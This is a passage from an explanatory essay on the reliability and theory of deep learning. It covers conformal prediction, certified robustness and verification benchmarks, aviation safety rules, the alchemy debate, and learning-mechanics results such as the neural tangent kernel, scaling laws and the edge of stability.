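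The simplest conformal interval also has the same width everywhere. For the straight line fitted earlier to y = x²/100 for x from 1 to 20, calibration examples from the same range would give a conformal margin of at most about ±0.6. The margin would be the same at x = 100, where the line is wrong by about 80. The ordinary prediction interval at least widened there. More elaborate scores can make the conformal interval widen too, but the 95% guarantee still wouldn't apply so far from the data.

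Smoothing and verification are closer to regression's Lipschitz constant, since both bound how much an answer can change when the input changes slightly. They give a separate bound for each image or region, which is more useful than a single constant for the whole input space. A user can compute the bound for a new image without knowing its correct label.

However, a guarantee that the answer stays the same doesn't show that it is right. If a network calls a dog a cat, smoothing may certify "cat" for every image within a radius of 0.58. The h²/8 bound for joined segments does limit the error, because its user knows how sharply the true function can bend. Nobody knows this about the function that turns photographs into labels. Verification avoids this problem only when people can state the correct behaviour, as they can for two aircraft on a collision course.

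### Does a guarantee for small pixel changes matter?

One objection to pixel guarantees is that real images seldom change by 8/255 in the worst possible direction. They change because of fog, a new camera or a different hospital, and a pixel guarantee covers none of these. A guarantee that the answer stays the same can even require the wrong answer, because some changes of 8/255 alter what people see, as the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study show.

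This is a good argument against defining safety by the pixel limit, but verification doesn't require pixel limits. A tool can check any change that someone can describe mathematically, and the 2026 competition included several such changes.

One benchmark places a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generative network takes a digit and a few numbers that control how much to slant it, so a verification tool can check the classifier on a whole range of slanted digits at once. The best tools solved all 72 tasks, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. The proofs don't cover kinds of slant that the generative network can't produce.

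Another benchmark concerns camera movement in a room. The winning tool proved 93 of the 100 properties, but they cover only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much farther than that between two frames, so a tool would have to combine a great many such proofs or find much better bounds to cover a realistic movement.

The objection therefore holds for most of today's certificates, but not for the methods in general. Many of the changes that matter most, such as a new scanner that stores images differently, have no mathematical description until somebody encounters them. Pixel guarantees are still useful against a deliberate attacker, who can search for the changes that rarely happen by chance.

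### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for safety-critical software, and regulators are still working out how to apply them to neural networks. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published detailed guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them and whose weights stay fixed during use. The agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that sets out principles and recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

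In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. They also have to test whether the trained model is stable under small changes and robust in adverse conditions, and to monitor the system in use. EASA also asks for quantified bounds on generalisation, but the classical bounds are vacuous for most deep networks, so developers have to rely mainly on test data.

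Test data alone can't support the strictest aviation targets. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, and the hours are independent and typical of its use, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. The target applies to the complete aircraft system, so a network can have a higher error rate if something else catches its mistakes.

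Formal verification can supply part of the missing evidence. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, gave the competition three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. The properties to be checked include limits on how far the estimate may move when some readings change by 5% to 40%, and requirements that it stay within a given range under certain conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks, proving that the property held in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17.

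These networks have 400 to 800 inputs and at most 262,000 parameters, and engineers can state in advance how a worn part should affect the readings. Nobody can write a comparable rule for every image of a runway. The developer of a camera network for landing therefore has to combine tests and monitoring with a pilot or a separate system that can take over.

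## Is an explanatory theory of deep learning emerging?

Researchers can now predict some aspects of how a network trains, such as the loss a large language model will reach or the learning rate that suits it. Some think these results are the start of a scientific theory of deep learning. But most of the results concern averages over many inputs, and work that connects training with extreme failures mostly covers simplified models.

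### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. He said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) explains that he meant the field relied more and more on tricks that work well but that nobody understands. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but that AI had become too important to society to rely on it.

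In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun of Facebook called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering almost always comes before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it matters in practice. He also considered the criticism dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years when the networks worked but weren't guaranteed to converge.

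LeCun's history is a good argument for using methods before anyone understands them, but it doesn't answer Rahimi's concern about relying on such methods when the stakes are high. Hutson reports in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi and several colleagues documented examples of the problem in 2018. They recommended removing parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. Such tests can show which parts matter, but they don't explain why those parts matter.

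### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that the missing theory is beginning to appear. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how weights move during training, much as mechanics describes how objects move. It should start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. They expect it to work best for aggregate quantities such as the average loss, just as the gas laws relate pressure to volume without describing individual molecules. Imbue, an AI company that funds the research, says the paper grew out of a week-long retreat and summarizes progress and open questions.

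A network without ReLUs is one of the simplest cases that theorists have solved. It computes a linear function of its inputs, but it doesn't train like linear regression, because the weights of successive layers multiply. Suppose a network learns a number s as the product of two weights, which start out small and equal. The gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so learning is slow at first. With very small steps, the product a grows at the rate 2a(s − a). If a starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 1.04 for s = 4 and at time 3.45 for s = 1, whereas ordinary regression would learn both at the same relative speed.

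Saxe and colleagues solved a general version in 2014, and their formulas matched experiments. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, whether or not those patterns will hold in another hospital, so they can learn a strong shortcut before a weaker but more reliable cue. Networks with ReLUs also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

### Very wide networks

Theorists can also solve very wide networks. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of n hidden neurons, using random weights of typical size 1, and divides the sum by √n. Most of the random terms cancel, so the network's output starts at about 1. Training can then shift every weight in the direction that helps. Because these shifts add up, each weight has to move by only about 1/√n to change the output by 1, or 0.001 for a million neurons. An attacker can change a linear model's output with tiny shifts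 in many inputs for the same reason.

Because the weights hardly move, the output changes almost in proportion to the shifts. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that training then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between inputs. The measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope at x) × (slope at x′)

Each slope is the rate at which the output for that input changes as the weight increases. If the output for a training input x′ is too low by e, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η raises the output for x by η × K(x, x′) × e, where K is the kernel. The kernel stays fixed during training, so one can calculate the final predictions without training the network.

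This approach accurately predicts the average test error of networks in this regime, and it reproduces double descent. But the hidden neurons respond to each image almost exactly as they did before training, so the network learns no new features. Theory based on the kernel therefore often overestimates how much data an ordinary network needs. The model is close to Rahimi and Recht's prize-winning one, which fits a linear function to fixed random features.

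Dividing the sum by n instead of √n changes this.

| Sum divided by | Output at the start | Shift needed per weight | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | About 1 | About 1/√n | Frozen |
| n | About 1/√n | About 1 | Learned |

Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate a network of three. With a small multiplier on the output, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three target neurons. With a multiplier 300 times as large, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Ordinary training usually requires learned features, but recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model comes close to the frozen regime.

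### Scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the test loss of language models falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters. If the exponent for computation were 0.05, a tenfold increase would reduce the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation.

Developers can use such laws to forecast the loss of a large network from smaller training runs. Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the laws have held across many orders of magnitude, although researchers still revise their exact form. He counts them among the few results in deep learning that extrapolate well.

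Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents in advance from the data and the network's design. One proposed explanation is that they depend on the dimension of the data. The error bound for joining dots with straight segments shows how this could work. The error shrinks with the square of the spacing between dots, so the squared error shrinks with the fourth power of the spacing. In d dimensions, n points are about n^(−1/d) apart, so the squared error is proportional to n^(−4/d). Data with 20 dimensions would have an exponent of 0.2. Simon and colleagues list several rival explanations, including superposition, and suggest predicting the exponents beforehand as the decisive test.

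### Learning rates that carry over to larger networks

Training a large network is too expensive to repeat with many learning rates, and the best rate for a small network usually doesn't suit a large one. The optimisers used for language models move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the more inputs a neuron has, the more its sum can change. In a simplified example, a neuron has 1,000 inputs of size 1, and a learning rate of 0.001 can change its sum by 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same rate can change it by 10. Dividing the rate by ten brings the change back to 1.

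Yang and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for all the layers of a network and called them the maximal update parameterisation. A developer who follows them can find a good learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. In tests with transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under the new rules.

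The theory behind the rules describes infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at practical widths. The best learning rate could in principle converge very slowly as width increases. Later work suggests that it depends largely on a few properties of the network that converge quickly.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent has a speed limit on a bowl-shaped loss. Suppose the loss is ½cw², where w is a weight and c is the curvature. The slope is cw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to

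w − ηcw = (1 − ηc) × w

The weight approaches 0 only if 1 − ηc lies between −1 and 1, so c must be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20.

| Curvature | Each step multiplies w by | Size of w after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 6.7 |

A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest curvature its sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 in 2021, using the whole training set for every step. At each learning rate η, the sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss kept falling in the long run, although on a quadratic loss the weights would diverge if the sharpness exceeded 2/η.

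In 2022, Damian and colleagues explained why training doesn't diverge. The loss ½vw² shows the main mechanism, because its curvature in the direction of w is v, which is itself an adjustable weight. The slope with respect to v is w²/2, so with a learning rate of η, each step lowers v by ηw²/2. When v is above 2/η, w swings more and more widely. These wider swings lower v faster, and once v is below 2/η, they die away. In a real network, further training then tends to raise the sharpness again. Nobody has explained that rise quantitatively for realistic networks.

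Cohen and colleagues went further in 2025 and derived equations for the path of the weights with the oscillations averaged out. The equations closely predict how real networks train, which makes this one of the best-tested results in learning mechanics. They cover several optimisers, but only when each step uses all the training data. Most practical training uses small random batches, and theorists have extended the analysis to such batches only in special cases.

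### Singular learning theory

Another approach, which builds on work by Watanabe, measures what share of the possible weight settings fit almost as well as the best one. If the loss near its minimum is w², the settings with a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum run from −0.01 to 0.01. If it is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, the share of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. In ordinary regression, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a network it can be much smaller.

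Suppose a Bayesian method gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits n examples. It will favour the region of settings with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

The table compares a simple region (loss 0.10, λ = 5) with a complex one (loss 0.08, λ = 50).

| Examples | Simple region | Complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 425 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,261 |
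| 100,000 | 10,058 | 8,576 |

The method switches to the complex region at about 22,500 examples, so the theory predicts that a model can change abruptly as the data grow. Some researchers hope to explain sudden changes during training in the same way. That goes beyond the prediction, because gradient descent doesn't average over settings, and a network in training usually gets more steps rather than more data. Simon and colleagues regard these researchers as allies, but report no measurement that tests the theory as directly as the sharpness experiments test 2/η.

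### Taking a trained network apart

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. One of its clearest successes concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but its accuracy on new examples jumps only much later. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. One way to solve such problems is to turn the numbers into angles. Nine hours is 270° and five hours is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock.

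They found that the network had learned a version of this method that uses sines and cosines, and confirmed it by removing parts of the calculation. The method had developed gradually while the network's accuracy on new examples was still poor, so measuring only accuracy had made steady progress look like a sudden jump.

An explanation at this level could in principle show why a particular network fails on a particular input, which an average can't do. But people already know an exact solution to clock arithmetic, and no one has a comparable formula for recognising a cat. Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. They hope learning mechanics can help by making precise the assumptions that interpretability relies on, such as the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction.

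### Which phenomena deserve an explanation?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) criticises researchers for spending too much effort on separate explanations for curiosities that hardly ever occur in practice. One example is grokking, which appears mostly on small artificial datasets. Attempts to produce it in realistic settings have failed. Another is double descent, which generally disappears with suitable regularisation and doesn't show up in studies of how language models scale.

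Their other example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. The evidence for it is good, but the known way to find the small network is to train the large one first, so it doesn't save any training. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has said that people shouldn't be working on it as a research area. By June 2025, the original papers on these three phenomena had more than 7,000 citations combined.

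Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to use such cases to test broad theories rather than ignore them, and to register predictions before running experiments. Most of the results that Simon and colleagues rely on are fairly relevant to practice, since scaling laws and learning rates matter in ordinary training. Adversarial examples and shortcuts also affect practical systems, so they deserve a prominent place in any broad theory.

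### Performance without understanding

Nguyen is more doubtful about how much anyone understands. He points out that medicine also works with incomplete theories, yet nobody calls it alchemy. He thinks deep learning differs because researchers often can't tell whether to look for an explanation of a network's behaviour in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training rule or the data.

He also explains that the field can advance without explanations because developers can repeatedly change a system and measure whether its benchmark score improves. Doctors can't experiment on patients this freely. But trial and error doesn't give users a way to know in advance where a network will be reliable. Nguyen gives two examples of what is missing: a general way to tell when an input is too unlike the training data, and a way to predict and prevent adversarial examples. By comparison, the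 theory of gravity explained both measurements made on Earth and the orbit of the Moon.

*Quick Paper Review*, an online response to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* by Simon and colleagues, finds a stronger case for *some* theory emerging than for that theory being broad or useful. Its author argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained known facts, and that the main exception, its rules for learning rates, could also have come from simple experiments or toy models. The reviewer adds that even if learning mechanics fully succeeded, it would not reveal the algorithm inside a particular network, so nobody could use it to audit that network.

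The two sides also disagree about whether the theory has been useful in practice. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models. Simon said in the interview with Imbue that the method for transferring learning rates was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and now shapes how people think about scaling. Neither side offers figures. Both accounts could be true if engineers still use the method but have forgotten the theory behind it.

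### The replies to the sceptics

One objection Simon and colleagues discuss is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They answer that large networks are recent, that far more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences also took decades to develop. These are good reasons not to give up, but they would apply equally to a search that eventually failed.

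They concede that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but argue that "local theories" of single parts are already useful. Examples include the rules for learning rates and a way to trace a prediction back to training examples with the neural tangent kernel. This is their best reply because it rests on existing results, but it supports a modest claim, since several useful local theories need not add up to a general one.

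Another objection is that networks mostly reflect their data, so the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think it needs both. A reader commenting on *Quick Paper Review* goes further, arguing that the failure of sophisticated theories to explain large models is evidence that the answer lies in the data. The reviewer replies that a rock given the same data wouldn't generalise, so the learner must matter too. The experiments on adversarial examples support this, because robustness depended on both the training images and the training method.

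### An accurate average can hide an extreme failure

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case, which is understandable given how loose the bounds for deep networks have been. But a theory could meet this standard and leave extreme failures unexplained. For example, a formula could predict a network's ordinary accuracy exactly without showing how far an attack could reduce it. None of the ten open problems they list is about adversarial examples or distribution shift.

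Simon and colleagues also point to evidence that different networks learn similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as models improve. Yet D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a single design could disagree widely on unusual photographs. How similar two networks appear depends on the measure, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, and presumably also on the images used to compare them.

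Theorists can predict averages that describe failure, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law for the loss under attack and Gilmer and colleagues' formula for spheres. A user can learn from such laws how fragile a type of network is, but not which photographs it will get wrong.

The same comment on *Quick Paper Review* draws a comparison with physics. Almost any collection of molecules can behave like a gas, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the particular sample. Adversarial weakness seems to resemble both cases in part. Attacks that transfer between networks must have fairly general causes, but a theory of averages is unlikely to predict attacks that work on only one network.

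### Predicting robustness from training

The edge of stability gives a limit on how unstable a network can be at its training examples. Take a fully connected network with a single output that fits n examples almost exactly, trained on half the mean squared error. The sharpness is then at least 1/n times the sum of the squared slopes of the output, over all weights, at any one example. A sharpness of 2/η therefore keeps this sum below 2n/η. Changing the input and changing the first layer's weights both affect the output through the same neurons, so the output's slope with respect to the input is at most

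stretch of the first layer × √(2n/η) / length of the input

Here the stretch is the largest factor by which the first layer can multiply a distance. With 50,000 images of length 30, a learning rate of 0.02 and a stretch of 1, the limit on the slope is about 75. An attack that shifts every pixel value by 8/255 has length 1.74, so at that slope it could change the output by about 130. A change of just over 1 is enough to reverse an answer of +1 or −1. The limit is therefore far too loose to guarantee that an answer survives such an attack, and it holds only at the training examples.

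A larger learning rate lowers this limit. Barsbey and colleagues reported in 2025 that large learning rates make networks more robust to shortcuts and easier to compress. But resistance to shortcuts is different from resistance to attacks, and learning rates also affect training in other ways, so this is weak evidence that sharpness is the cause.

The effect of longer training is harder to predict. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work by Prieto and colleagues in which adversarial robustness kept improving after ordinary accuracy levelled off. By contrast, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Fu and Wang that adversarial training makes networks less robust if it continues for too long. Peng and Yang's fuel-economy network also became more fragile as it fitted its training data more closely. These studies differ in their data and training methods, and a good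 theory of training would predict the outcome in each case.

Several proofs derive fragility from training, such as those for clustered data and Hao and Zhang's for fitted noise. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* examines whether ordinary training in the frozen regime produces robust models. According to the paper, most earlier theory on the robustness of overfitted models concerns linear regression. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the exact course of adversarial training when each step uses randomly chosen examples.

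In adversarial distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a robust teacher, but a highly robust teacher sometimes fails to make its student more robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses training on artificial data made of patches and traces this failure to the teacher's effect on which features the student learns. This is close to what a theory of failure should do, since it explains a surprising result through the steps of training.

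Statistical physics offers another approach, which doesn't follow training step by step. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault (2026) derives an exact formula for the adversarial robustness of dense Hopfield networks, which store patterns as low points of an energy function. Thériault uses the formula to explain why their robustness changes with how they have learned the data. The result applies to a network trained on data generated by another network of the same kind, and such data are far simpler than photographs.

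None of this work predicts the robust accuracy of an ordinary image classifier before someone attacks it. But fragility persists in simplified models, so theorists can study it in the settings where they have made the most progress.
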